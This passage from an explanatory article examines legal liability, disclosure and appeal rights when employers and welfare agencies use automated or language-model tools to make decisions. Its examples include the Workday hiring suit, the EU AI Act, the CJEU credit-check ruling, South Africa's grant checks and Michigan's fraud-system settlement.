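The plaintiffs' reports of rejection are weak evidence that the software raised the rejection rate, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have presumably been rejected by most employers. The missing data is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Applicants rarely know whether a tool scored them, and nobody can calculate a selection rate for older people without knowing applicants' ages.

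Employers could also be liable if Workday loses, because an agent acts on an employer's behalf. If Workday wins because employers make the decisions, those employers will find it harder to blame the software.

Companies that supply the underlying language models try to limit their own exposure by contract. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, migration and essential government services. Google's policy, revised in December 2024, requires human supervision for automated decisions that could harm people's rights in areas such as employment and social welfare.

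These terms give claimants little protection. They are part of a contract between the supplier and its customer, which a claimant normally cannot enforce. They also require human review but not that it catch mistakes, so an official who approves every recommendation might satisfy them.

The supplier's terms may also affect who has to do the paperwork in Europe. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system becomes its legal "provider", with much heavier duties. A benefits agency might do this just by writing a prompt that asks whether claimants are eligible. The original supplier must then give the agency documentation and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not turn its system into a high-risk one. No court has considered whether a rule against unreviewed decisions is clear enough to qualify for this exception,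 because the duties do not apply yet. An agency should settle this in the contract before it builds anything.

### What the person is owed

People cannot easily challenge a model's role in a decision if they do not know that a model was used. The GDPR gives people a right to know about solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require notice when high-risk systems only assist with decisions, which covers most yes-or-no recommendations. New York City's hiring law already requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using a covered tool.

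American benefit claimants have strong procedural rights, but these predate language models. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must give welfare recipients notice and a chance to be heard before it ends their payments. Federal law also guarantees a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim a state denies. Neither rule clearly requires an agency to disclose that a model drafted the decision.

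The EU's Court of Justice set a fairly demanding standard for explaining automated decisions in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that one useful explanation might be to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different.

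That suggestion suits language models well, because a deployer can change one fact in the file and run the model again. The deployer could then tell a claimant, for example, that the model would have recommended approval if the file had contained the missing payslip. The deployer would have to repeat the run several times to rule out random variation.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The July 2026 regulation did not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so claimants will probably get little from it before then.

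An explanation is useful only if the person can correct the mistake. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with almost no income, shows how such mistakes can happen. The state accepted only online applications and used automated checks of bank accounts and government databases, not a language model. Any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

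In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reports that the number of grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital application process, though other changes in the grant's rules may also have contributed. People the system refused could appeal only online, which was little help to those who had trouble applying online.

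In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, so the ruling could still change; the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026. Gaffley stresses that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful in South Africa.

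A language model could repeatedly make the mistake of treating every deposit in a bank statement as income. To correct it on appeal, an official would need to consider the claimant's explanation and new evidence, not just run the same file through the same model. Claimants also need a way to appeal by phone, on paper or in person.

An appeal can restore a payment without compensating someone who was evicted while waiting for it. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people whom the state's automated system had wrongly accused of unemployment fraud could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement nine years after the system began making accusations.

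Even a good right of appeal may not make people comfortable with a model. The Max Planck Society describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to choose AI than other participants.

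People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials and legislators could easily make the same mistake if they rely on their own reactions or on the average opinion. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly, and many in Britain preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was just as fast and accurate. The choices were hypothetical, so recipients with overdue rent might decide differently.
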